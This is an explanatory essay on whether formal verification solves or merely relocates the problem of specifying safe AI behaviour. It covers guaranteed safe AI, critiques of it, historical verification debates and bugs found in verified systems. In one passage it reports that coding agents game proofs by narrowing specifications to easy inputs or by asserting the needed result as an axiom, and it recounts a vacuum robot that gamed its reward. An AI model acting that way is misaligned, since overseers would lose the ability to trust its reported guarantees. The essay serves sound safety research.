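# Does formal verification solve the problem of specifying what we want from AI, or only move it?

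## What does a safety proof establish, and what does it assume?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. A computer can check the proof step by step. Engineers have used the method mostly where a bug would be very expensive, because testing can try only some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core that its developers checked mathematically against a formal description of what it should do.

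Most software is never proved correct, because the proof takes far more human labour than writing the program. Language models are reducing that labour. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal descriptions of programs and had them write both the program and the proof. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the nine models.

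Some researchers now want AI systems to come with proofs of safety. But someone must first write down what "safe" means, and critics hold that this is the hard part.

### A sorting program

A program that sorts lists of numbers should turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. To verify it, someone first writes a specification, which states in a formal language what the program must do. A natural first attempt is "the output is in ascending order".

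Suppose a programmer submits a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list counts as sorted because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so a valid proof takes about one line, even though the program is useless.

The repair is well known. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) contains a verified sorting algorithm in Rocq, a program for writing and checking proofs. Its specification has two parts, which must hold for every list *l* and the sorting function *f*:

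permutation (*f l*) *l* ∧ IsSorted (*f l*)

The repaired specification requires the output to be sorted and to contain the same numbers as the input. The empty-list program fails the second requirement on any non-empty list. Since the proof about that program contains no mistake, checking the proof doesn't lead to this repair. Somebody has to see that a program that passed is no good and work out what the specification left out.

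Even the repaired specification sets no limit on running time. A program that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one satisfies both parts, but twenty numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings, so the program may take too long to be useful.

Weak specifications also occur outside textbooks. Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand five successful outputs for each combination of language and data source in their benchmark. In roughly 9% of these outputs the specification was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation of the original. The sample was small, so the percentages are rough. The checker had accepted a proof for every one of these programs, and the researchers counted trivial solutions as correct when a weak specification allowed them.

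### The environment comes into the proof

In general, verification takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The verifier then returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property.

A proof about a sorting program assumes little about the program's environment, only that its inputs are lists of numbers. A proof about a device driver needs more, and *Trustworthy AI* (2020) suggests a model of the operating system around it. A proof about a machine that moves among people needs a model of people. AI safety researchers usually call this component the world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.

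A verification theorem is always conditional. Russell and colleagues put it in the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". They point out that a verified system can still turn out badly if the assumptions φ are false in the real world, or if the system satisfies the requirements ψ but behaves in a way that people find highly undesirable.

### A warehouse robot

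Suppose a warehouse owner wants a proof that a delivery robot never touches a person. No control software can stop someone from leaning on a parked robot, so the specification defines "touch" as contact made while the robot is moving. It requires that whenever the robot's speed is above zero, its distance from every person is also above zero.

The world model is as follows. People walk at up to 2 metres per second, in any direction, and can turn at any moment. The robot's sensors pick up everybody who comes within 2.1 metres. The robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which brings it to a halt after another 0.5 seconds. In those 0.7 seconds:

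- the robot covers 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.675 metres;
- a person covers at most 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 metres.

The total is 2.075 metres. This is enough to prove that a robot that brakes whenever somebody comes within 2.1 metres, and stays still until everybody is farther away than that, never touches anyone while it is moving.

The modeller deliberately lets the people in this model reverse direction in an instant, which real people cannot do. A model that allows every behaviour possible in the real world, and possibly more, is an overapproximation. If the robot is safe against every behaviour in the model, it is also safe against the real ones, so nobody has to predict where a given worker will walk. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) recommends checking the decision-making part of an autonomous system this way, using a coarse overapproximation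 built from an analysis of the inputs it can receive.

A safety proof applies to the real world only if its model covers what can happen there. A worker who runs at 4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres while the robot is stopping, so the robot can hit him even if the proof contains no error. The owner could raise the model's limit on workers' speed to 12.5 metres per second, a little faster than any sprinter has ever run. The robot would then have to brake for anyone within about 9.5 metres, and in a busy warehouse it would hardly move. At the other extreme, a model with no people in it makes the proof trivial and worthless. Some systems have environments that are harder to model, and *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) warns that engineers may struggle to describe an environment accurately and in enough detail, and sometimes can't do it at all.

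Suppose every assumption holds. A fire alarm goes off while the robot is passing an emergency exit, and people walk briskly towards the door. The robot detects them, brakes, and stays still while anyone is nearby, blocking the exit. It has touched nobody, and it stays there because it is following the rule that the proof relies on.

The robot's rule is what formal methods researchers call a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) defines a safety property as a yes-or-no test on traces, where a trace is the record of one run of the system. The system has the property only if every trace it can produce passes. A robot that is never switched on satisfies its rule because it does nothing.

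### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed proposal for applying all this to AI is a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

- a world model;
- a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides a proof, open to audit, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

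The AI system's output has to get past the verifier before it takes effect. A checker in this position is a gatekeeper.

Their definition sets three conditions. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, which can be a full proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification, using overapproximation where feasible.

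The word "relevant" limits the last condition. The warehouse owner's specification concerns contact with people, so the world model can leave out doors, alarms and fire and still meet the condition. A gap in the specification can therefore become a gap in the model, and then checking against the model cannot reveal the problem with the fire exit.

In the formal version, the specification is a function ψ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the rule by which the AI chooses its actions) and a world model *m*. For the robot, the number could be the probability of getting through a year without touching anyone. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The world model can return a set of probability distributions for what happens next, which allows overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest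 overapproximating human behaviour by having the model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier then has to check the specification against all of them.

The guarantee is reliable only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies more than is true. If a sound verifier puts the probability of failure at no more than one in a million, then the true probability, relative to the world model, is one in a million or less. A formal proof is the special case where the bound is zero. To rely on a proof, people need to trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. They do not need to understand the proof or the AI system.

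A safety proof holds only relative to a world model, which is a large qualification, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to quantify it. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably satisfies its specification in the model for *n* steps will then satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and each step takes one second, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after 10,000 steps, which is under three hours. The system may do far better than that, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

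### Eight levels of specification

Specifications differ enormously in how much they cover. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each kind would give if somebody managed to implement it:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system's safety |
| 2 | A text in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written specifications for limited safety properties that are fairly easy to express formally |
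| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Specifications that an AI composes from parts, all of which humans have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written specifications for comprehensive safety properties, which take substantial effort to formalise |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The warehouse robot's rule belongs to level 3, which covers hand-written, limited properties. Engineers routinely write specifications like it. Standard cases include avoiding collisions in robotics and keeping a drone or another physical system inside a safe region.

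Level 4 adds learned predicates. A predicate is a yes-or-no test such as "this is a person" or "this is an emergency exit", and at level 4 a neural network has learned the test from data because nobody could write it out by hand. Learned predicates let a specification include more concepts, but a proof that the robot never touches anything the network labels as a person doesn't cover a worker in a bulky costume whom the network labels as a pallet.

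Specifications quickly get harder to write as the examples become more ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

### Checking the system and checking the specification

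To build a dependable system, safety engineers specify the properties they want, validate that these are the right properties, design and implement a system to meet them, and verify that the finished system does. Russell and colleagues sum up verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validation as "Did I build the right system?"

Formal proof can verify that a system meets its specification. It can also help with design, since engineers can build a system together with its proof. But it can't validate the specification itself, because there is no second formal statement of "desirable" to prove the specification against. *Sciduction* (2012) notes that in hardware and software verification, specifications are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent, and that the question of when verification is finished often comes down to "have we written enough properties (and the right ones)?"

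AI researchers call the corresponding difficulty outer alignment, the problem of stating an objective or rule that captures what its authors intend. A companion problem is that a system may fail to take on even a correct objective in the intended way. A proof about behaviour helps with the companion problem but not with outer alignment. It covers what the system does in the world model regardless of how training went, and it holds even if nobody can interpret the system's inner workings.

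Outer alignment is harder when the system is good at finding solutions. Once a system optimises for a measure, that measure tends to stop tracking its goal (the Goodhart effect). Russell and colleagues borrow a textbook's example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that, in their own proposal, a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable when the AI system has strong planning abilities.

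### What a specification permits and what people accept

We can state the relation between proof and intention exactly using two sets. The pass set, *P*, contains every behaviour the specification permits. The acceptable set, *A*, contains every behaviour people would accept. *A* is an idealisation, because people disagree about what is acceptable and nobody has a full list. The specification gap is the difference between the two sets.

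Write *X* for the behaviours that the system can show in the real world and *M* for those it can show in the world model. The owner of the robot wants to know that *X* lies inside *A*. The argument for that is a chain:

*X* ⊆ *M* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *A*

Overapproximation links *X* to *M*, because the model allows everything that really happens. Verification links *M* to *P*, and validation has to link *P* to *A*. Without that last link, the system may still behave well, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

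*P* and *A* can stand to each other in three ways (leaving aside a specification so wrong that they share nothing).

They can be equal. Level 7 would make them equal for everything, and the full sorting specification makes them equal for a user who cares only about the output and doesn't mind waiting.

A specification is sufficient if *P*, the set of behaviours it permits, lies inside *A*, the set of acceptable behaviours. It may forbid much that is harmless, but any system that meets it behaves acceptably. Dalrymple and colleagues call safety predicates with this aim "conservative". If *A* instead lies inside *P*, the specification permits every acceptable behaviour and some unacceptable ones too. For example, "the output is in ascending order" permits every correct sorting program, but also a program that always returns an empty list.

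The behaviors a specification permits and the behaviors people would accept can also overlap only partly, as they do for the warehouse robot. Its specification forbids some things that people would accept, such as brushing a worker's sleeve while handing over a box, but it allows the robot to block a fire exit. The owner can add a clause about exits, but then has to think of everything else the robot could obstruct by standing still in the wrong place, such as a ladder, a sprinkler valve, or the only aisle wide enough for a wheelchair.

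## What is the argument that verification only moves the problem?

The warehouse owner can prove that the robot keeps to its rule, but can't prove that it is the right rule. Critics see the same difficulty in every safety proof. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A proof shows only that a system meets its specification.
2. The people or machines that write the specification may get it wrong.
3. No proof can show that the specification matches what people want.
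4. So nobody can be more confident that the system is safe than that its specification is right.

Nobody disputes that a proof is relative to a specification. Verification tools "remain idle" until somebody supplies one, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) puts it.

There is also good evidence that specifications go wrong. Bursuc and colleagues found weak specifications in programs that had already passed the proof checker. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes two ways an AI agent that writes its own specification can end up with a worthless proof. The agent can restrict the specification to easy inputs. For example, a program that returns every list unchanged is a provably correct sorting program if the specification covers only lists with one number. The agent can also add a rule to the proof system that asserts the result it needs, and the checker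 may then accept the proof. Even a correctness theorem written in good faith often covers only runs that finish. A program that runs forever satisfies any such theorem, so engineers have to prove separately that a program stops.

The claim that no proof can show a specification to be right needs a qualification. Some requirements, such as the definition of a data format, are formal from the start, and engineers can sometimes prove that a new specification is equivalent to one of these, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). For requirements in ordinary language, the final decision rests on human judgement, "since no computation can decide it". But somebody also had to write the data format's definition, so the equivalence proof is only as useful as that definition.

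Software can help with the judgement. *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) presents a tool in which one language model translates a specification back into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. This can catch a specification that doesn't match the request, but it does not check the request itself. If the warehouse owner never mentioned fire exits, the specification can omit them and still match the request.

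The conclusion is a little too strong. Suppose the owner is 90% confident that any robot that meets the specification will behave acceptably and, after some testing, 60% confident that this robot meets it. If the two are independent, the owner can be 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% confident that the robot both meets the specification and will behave acceptably. If the world model is right, a proof raises the 60% to 100% and the total to 90%. A better proof can't raise it further. If the owner were only 10% confident in the specification, the same proof would raise the total from 6% to 10%, which would hardly justify the effort.

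But a robot may behave well even if its specification is flawed. If the chance of that is one half, the owner's confidence after the proof is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, above the 90% confidence in the specification. So the argument limits how much confidence the proof can supply, and any further confidence must come from elsewhere. One half may be much too high for a system that searches hard for ways to score well, because it may find gaps in its specification that a robot braking by a fixed rule wouldn't search for.

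### Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson

The phrase about moving the problem comes from *Formal Verification is Overrated*, an October 2024 talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) tells the proponents of guaranteed safe AI that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He says somebody now has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough, and that the verification is sound.

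He doesn't mention the specification at that point, but earlier in the talk he distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and calls each gap between them a substantial difficulty for formal methods. His complaint is therefore broader than the numbered argument, which concerns only the gap between what people want and what the specification requires.

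Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He says he likes formal verification and wants it included among safety methods, but objects to over-claiming. A threat model is also much like a specification, since a list of the things you're worried about is a first draft of a safety specification. He doubts that formalising the list and proving things about it is worth the extra work. In the warehouse, someone who asked what could go wrong when the robot stands still might well have thought of the fire exit, but checking the proof would not have led anyone to consider it.

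Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is mostly about world models. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She quotes Dickson's view that proofs will at best concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and she treats the "intent-specification gap" as a separate objection.

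Dickson also places many of the greatest challenges in modelling and specification, before any proving starts, and one of his examples shows how modelling and specification differ. He doesn't expect chatbots to come with proofs that they will never misinform anyone. Such a proof would need a model of how readers use what the chatbot tells them. It would also need a definition of misinformation, which even a perfect model of the readers wouldn't supply. For example, the definition has to settle whether a genuine photograph counts as misinformation when it misleads people because somebody posted it out of context.

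### Are there mathematical limits?

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, a three-page summary of ongoing work, Young (2025) argues that the difficulty is mathematical as well as practical. Young makes separate claims about the amount of computation required and about information.

The claim about computing time concerns an AI system that checks whether it has understood its instructions. Suppose the instructions contain ambiguous words, each with two possible meanings, and some of these meanings make no sense together. The system has to find out whether it can choose a meaning for every word without a conflict. With 50 ambiguous words there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. Young proves that a simplified version of this task is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. Young infers that any system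 that makes such judgements quickly must use rules of thumb, which can miss unusual cases.

This result is about the worst case, and many NP-complete problems are manageable in practice. It also doesn't apply directly to guaranteed safe AI, where people settle what words like "harm" mean when they write the specification in a formal language. But the result still fits the critics' view quite well, because people have to resolve the ambiguity when writing the specification instead of when checking it.

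The claim about information treats harm as a random quantity *O* and the specification as another quantity *I*. The entropy H(*O*) measures how uncertain we are about what is harmful, and the mutual information I(*O*;*I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's "informational gap" is the inequality

I(*O*;*I*) < H(*O*)

which means that, if harm is ambiguous or depends on context, some uncertainty always remains.

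Even if that is right, a specification can be safe while being a poor guide to which actions are harmful. A specification that forbids every action removes no uncertainty about which ones are harmful, but it permits no harmful actions (leaving aside the harm of doing nothing). The inequality rules out a perfect match between the pass set and the acceptable set, but it doesn't rule out a sufficient specification, because a sufficient specification may also forbid some acceptable actions.

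Young proposes limiting a machine's speed, force and reach in hardware, much as a circuit breaker trips at a certain current whatever the software is doing. Somebody still has to pick the limits, but "never push with more than 50 newtons" is far easier to write down and check than "never harm anyone".

### Three versions of the charge

People who say that verification only moves the problem can mean at least three things:

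- The guarantee is conditional on the specification and the world model.
- The difficulty is conserved, so that writing a good enough specification is as hard as the original safety problem.
- The proof makes matters worse, because people trust it more than they should.

Advocates accept that the guarantee is conditional. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI does not promise "100% safety".

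The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long studied mathematical approaches to AI safety, conceded this point in the title of its 2013 article *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The article opens with an encryption system from 1979. Its inventor, Michael Rabin, proved that an attacker could decrypt messages only by factoring a very large number, and people called the system "provably secure". But an attacker who picks a few numbers and gets the owner to decrypt them can use the answers to factor the large number. Rabin's theorem is still true, but it doesn't protect anyone against this attack.

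Researchers disagree about whether verification makes the specification problem easier or only moves it. Some of the best support for the critics comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who concede that, because of the Goodhart effect, a measurable proxy for harm may "reliably come apart" from people's judgements of harm. If a specification has to be nearly perfect before it can constrain a powerful optimiser, writing it may be as hard as outer alignment, in which case the proof would not make the problem easier.

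Ammann replies that a safety specification can state which conditions a particular system may enter, such as the acceptable states of an electrical grid, without describing human preferences as a whole. In the comments on her post, a researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI argues that the proofs limit errors to the gap between the world and the model and the gap between the world and the specification. The researcher thinks narrowing the second gap is conceptually easier than solving alignment. This is an opinion about work that mostly hasn't been done yet, and another commenter calls the whole programme "vaporware".

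The same critic complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the urgent need for guarantees on near-future AI to argue that it is important. Ammann partly agrees. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. So whether verification only moves the difficulty probably depends on the domain. Engineers already know how to bound a power grid's voltages and temperatures, and a specification for the grid can leave out most human values. Nobody has a comparable list of quantities to bound for a general-purpose assistant.

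It is also hard to tell how much of the difficulty is permanent. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that turning human intentions into something a machine can check has not yet become a recognisable engineering discipline. That helps explain why specifications are bad today, but it is weak evidence that they will stay bad, because a task that few people have practised may get easier. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that most other approaches to AI safety need formal specifications too.

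The argument that proofs make matters worse depends on how people react to them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that translations from ordinary language into logic usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often get the meaning wrong. Verification built on such translations "risks false assurance". Loose descriptions of verification add to the risk. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), formal verification guarantees that systems "behave exactly as intended", which is true only if the specification captures the intention. A busy executive may remember only the guarantee, even though the same passage warns that verification cannot eliminate all risks.

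The survey shows that proofs can be empty, but it doesn't settle whether people then drop other precautions. The proof may well leave the warehouse workers worse off if the owner cancels the safety inspection because of it, but it's hard to see what harm it does if the inspection goes ahead. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, worries more about the lack of proofs. In a comment on Ammann's post, he argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability. That's a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't establish how much to trust one whose specification nobody has checked.

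### When is moving the problem progress?

Moving the problem can make it easier to solve, depending on whether the specification is smaller, easier to inspect, and more tolerant of error than what it replaces.

Machines that synthesise DNA are a good test case because the two sides have different specifications in mind. Hatfield-Dodds understands Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark to be proposing machines that verify a DNA sequence is safe for humans, and objects that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replies, in the discussion of Ammann's post, that they never proposed this. He says a biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and the machine would provably make only sequences on that list.

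The rule "make only what is on the list" is much shorter than a formal definition of "safe for humans", which would have to include a good deal of biology. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar comparison about world models, noting that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy that plays chess well. But the rule is short partly because the board makes the biological judgments. Even counting the board's work, the list requires less than the formal definition, because the board only has to judge the sequences that laboratories request, one at a time, and never has to define harm in general.

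Even a short specification can be hard to inspect. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which presents a method for building verified software with AI agents, notes that formal statements, like code, are hard to read. It describes whether the specification matches what the human wants as the question that verification is "most often accused of merely relocating". In its method, an agent interviews the human in ordinary English and records the criteria for success before work begins, so that nobody can quietly change them later. People still have to review what the proof states.

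But the specification only has to be easier to inspect than whatever people would otherwise rely on. For an AI system, the alternative may be a network with billions of parameters, which Hatfield-Dodds himself calls "completely intractable to reason about". A biosafety board can look up each sequence on a list and argue about it, which it can't do with the network's parameters.

How much error is tolerable depends on which mistakes are likely and how much harm they do. If the board leaves a harmless sequence off a list of allowed sequences, a laboratory has to wait, but if it includes a dangerous one, the machine will make it and the proof will still be valid. With a list of forbidden sequences, the dangerous mistake is leaving something off. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but such a machine may still make any pathogen that nobody thought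 to forbid. A list of allowed sequences is therefore safer for most laboratories, because forgetting something usually only causes a delay. It can still fail if the board checks each sequence separately and somebody orders several harmless ones that become dangerous when joined.

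## How have proven systems failed through their specifications?

The objection that verification only moves the problem is much older than AI safety. Computer scientists argued about it from 1979 to the end of the 1980s, when hardly anyone had verified a program of useful size. Since then, researchers have verified a compiler, an operating system core and several servers, and others have searched such systems for remaining bugs.

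### The dispute of 1979 to 1988

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". Their main argument was that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it, which tends to expose mistakes. They thought nobody would do this for a proof about a program. They imagined a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, which the programmer could only take on faith.

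De Millo and colleagues also objected, as critics of guaranteed safe AI do today, that no formal method can cover the step from an informal wish to a formal program. They thought this self-evident and said they wouldn't reject verification because of it. They also had practical complaints. Real specifications are long and peculiar (the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates), and they change all the time. A proof that a program matches its specification is worth something only if the two were derived independently, but in practice people keep adjusting each to fit the other.

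De Millo and colleagues also feared overconfidence. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for errors while a program runs, because verified programs weren't supposed to have any.

Small programs now check the proofs that no human would read, which weakens the argument about trust. De Millo and colleagues were wrong that, for a real-life program, the message "will never read 'VERIFIED'". But the step from informal requirements to a formal specification is still informal.

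Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* who worries about systems without proofs, says the 1979 paper by De Millo and colleagues set computer science back by decades. He blames the attitude behind it for today's buggy and insecure software. At least one reader seems to have been put off. In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a manager in business computing, thanked the journal for explaining why he shouldn't look for proofs that his programs were correct. But one letter isn't enough evidence that a whole field lost decades, and the cost of verification may explain as much. De Millo and colleagues could point out that nobody had yet verified a working system. Leslie Lamport, who answered them in another *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later complained that they had compared sensible engineering without verification to a view held only by the most naive advocates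 of verification, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) argues that proving a program correct doesn't show that its model of the world is right. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers hadn't foreseen. Smith saw no reason to think a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm. Engineers write both the program and the specification in terms of a model of the world, so if the model leaves out the moon, comparing the two won't reveal the omission. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

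Smith also shows how hard it is to patch a specification. Suppose a program must factor a number *C*, and the specification asks for *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. If the specification then forbids 1, the program returns −1 and −14. If it also requires positive numbers, no program can satisfy it for 7 or any other prime. He still thought proofs useful, because people find many simple mistakes while trying to construct one.

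The philosopher James Fetzer went furthest, arguing in *Program verification* (1988) that deduction can deal with an algorithm, because it is a logical structure, but not with a program running on a machine, because that is a physical cause. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had claimed that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it.

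Fetzer's article drew many letters, and Barwise reviewed the better ones in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). William Bevier and two colleagues replied that physical circuits behave so nearly like their mathematical descriptions that the difference hardly matters, and that Fetzer's reasoning would rule out physics too. Barwise thought that a correctness theorem is about a mathematical model, and that people go wrong when they forget this. But he also thought the models of computers were better than most models in applied mathematics.

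Later critics gave Fetzer less credit. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says the argument works only against somebody who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues in a few lines that if a specification requires nothing, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but the proof is as worthless as the one about the program that always returns an empty list. Fetzer later put his point more mildly in an online exchange (Fetzer and Martin, 1990), writing that it becomes a matter of how confident people need to be in a system, and that they can't know how it will perform without testing it.

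### Where the world enters the argument

In the 1990s two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, worked out a scheme that shows where Smith's problem arises. It has three parts:

- the requirement *R*, which is what people want to be true in the world;
- the domain assumptions *W*, which describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does;
- the specification *S*, which says how the machine must behave, using only things that the machine can sense or control.

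The engineer has to show that

*W*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that the requirement follows from the domain assumptions and the specification together. For the warehouse robot, *R* is the ban on touching anyone while moving, *S* is the braking rule, stated in terms of what the sensors report, and *W* includes the limit on how fast people walk and the assumption that the sensors work. Jackson and Zave use "specification" more narrowly than the proponents of guaranteed safe AI, whose safety specification describes effects in the world and so corresponds to a formal version of *R*.

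The blocked fire exit was a fault in *R*. A landing accident in Warsaw in 1993 is a well-known example of a false *W*.

After touchdown an airliner slows down with the help of reverse thrust from its engines and of spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Using them fully in flight could bring the plane down, so the computers of the Airbus A320 keep them locked until it has landed. The computers can't sense "on the ground" directly and have to rely on signals from the landing gear. In simplified form:

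- *R*: reverse thrust is available ⇔ the plane is on the ground
- *S*: reverse thrust is available ⇔ the wheel signals are on
- *W*: the wheel signals are on ⇔ the plane is on the ground

The requirement *R* follows immediately from the specification *S* and the assumptions about the world *W*. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa crew landing at Warsaw expected a crosswind, so they came in fast and banked slightly to the right. They had a tailwind instead. The right wheels touched the wet runway about nine seconds before the left ones and didn't spin up as they would have on a dry surface. The plane was on the ground, but the signals that were supposed to show it were missing, so the computers kept the spoilers and reverse thrust locked. The plane ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

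The real braking logic combined the weight on each side of the landing gear with the speed of the wheels. The plane's own speed and the wind also contributed to the accident. Nobody had formally proved this system, so the Warsaw accident wasn't a failure of verification. But the logic did what its specification required, so a valid proof that it met *S* would not have kept the plane on the runway.

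### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which all have proofs. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data so that the service keeps running if one crashes. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right.

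The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, and wrote down suspicions about what might be wrong. They tested the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and produced errors in the file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also reported the bugs to the developers, who fixed or confirmed nearly all of them. They found 16:

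| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between verified code and the rest | 11 | A server erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could pass incorrect programs as verified |
| Specification | 2 | A specification allowed the server to carry out one request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, in a study that took more than eight months. Comparable systems without proofs, including mature ones, have many known protocol bugs.

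In Jackson and Zave's terms, most of the 16 bugs were false domain assumptions. For example, Chapar's algorithms were designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could leave a server's users with stale data indefinitely. Verdi relied on the operating system to hand over each client request all at once, and crashed when it received only part of one.

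One of the 11 interface bugs is harder to classify. A Verdi server ran out of memory for nested function calls when it tried to help another server that was more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that failed came from verified code, but the proof did not cover memory use. The sorting specification similarly set no limit on running time.

The specification bug in the table was in IronFleet. Suppose a client asks the server to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the message twice. A user would expect the counter to go up by 1. IronFleet's program did filter out duplicates, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers answered that they had known about the omission and hadn't understood the property they proved to include this guarantee, so two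 groups of experts had expected different things from the same specification.

The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. A user who sees a post announcing a new photo should also be able to see the photo. The program checked for the post instead, after it had already confirmed that the post was there, so the check could never fail.

Neither specification bug made the existing servers return wrong results, but both could have let a faulty program pass verification. There may also be more than two such bugs. A lost message or a crash is easy to recognise as a fault, but finding a gap in a specification requires knowing what it should require, and Fonseca and colleagues say the gap in IronFleet's wasn't obvious to them at first. The three systems were research prototypes, and the researchers warn against generalising from so few cases.

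### CompCert

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved that much of this translation preserves the code's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that version was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers.

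Six bugs found in the CompCert compiler silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified part that first reads the program. One made CompCert wrongly compare −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit into the 16 bits available, because the description left out that limit. The next program in the chain caught the error. CompCert also had a handful of bugs that made it crash.

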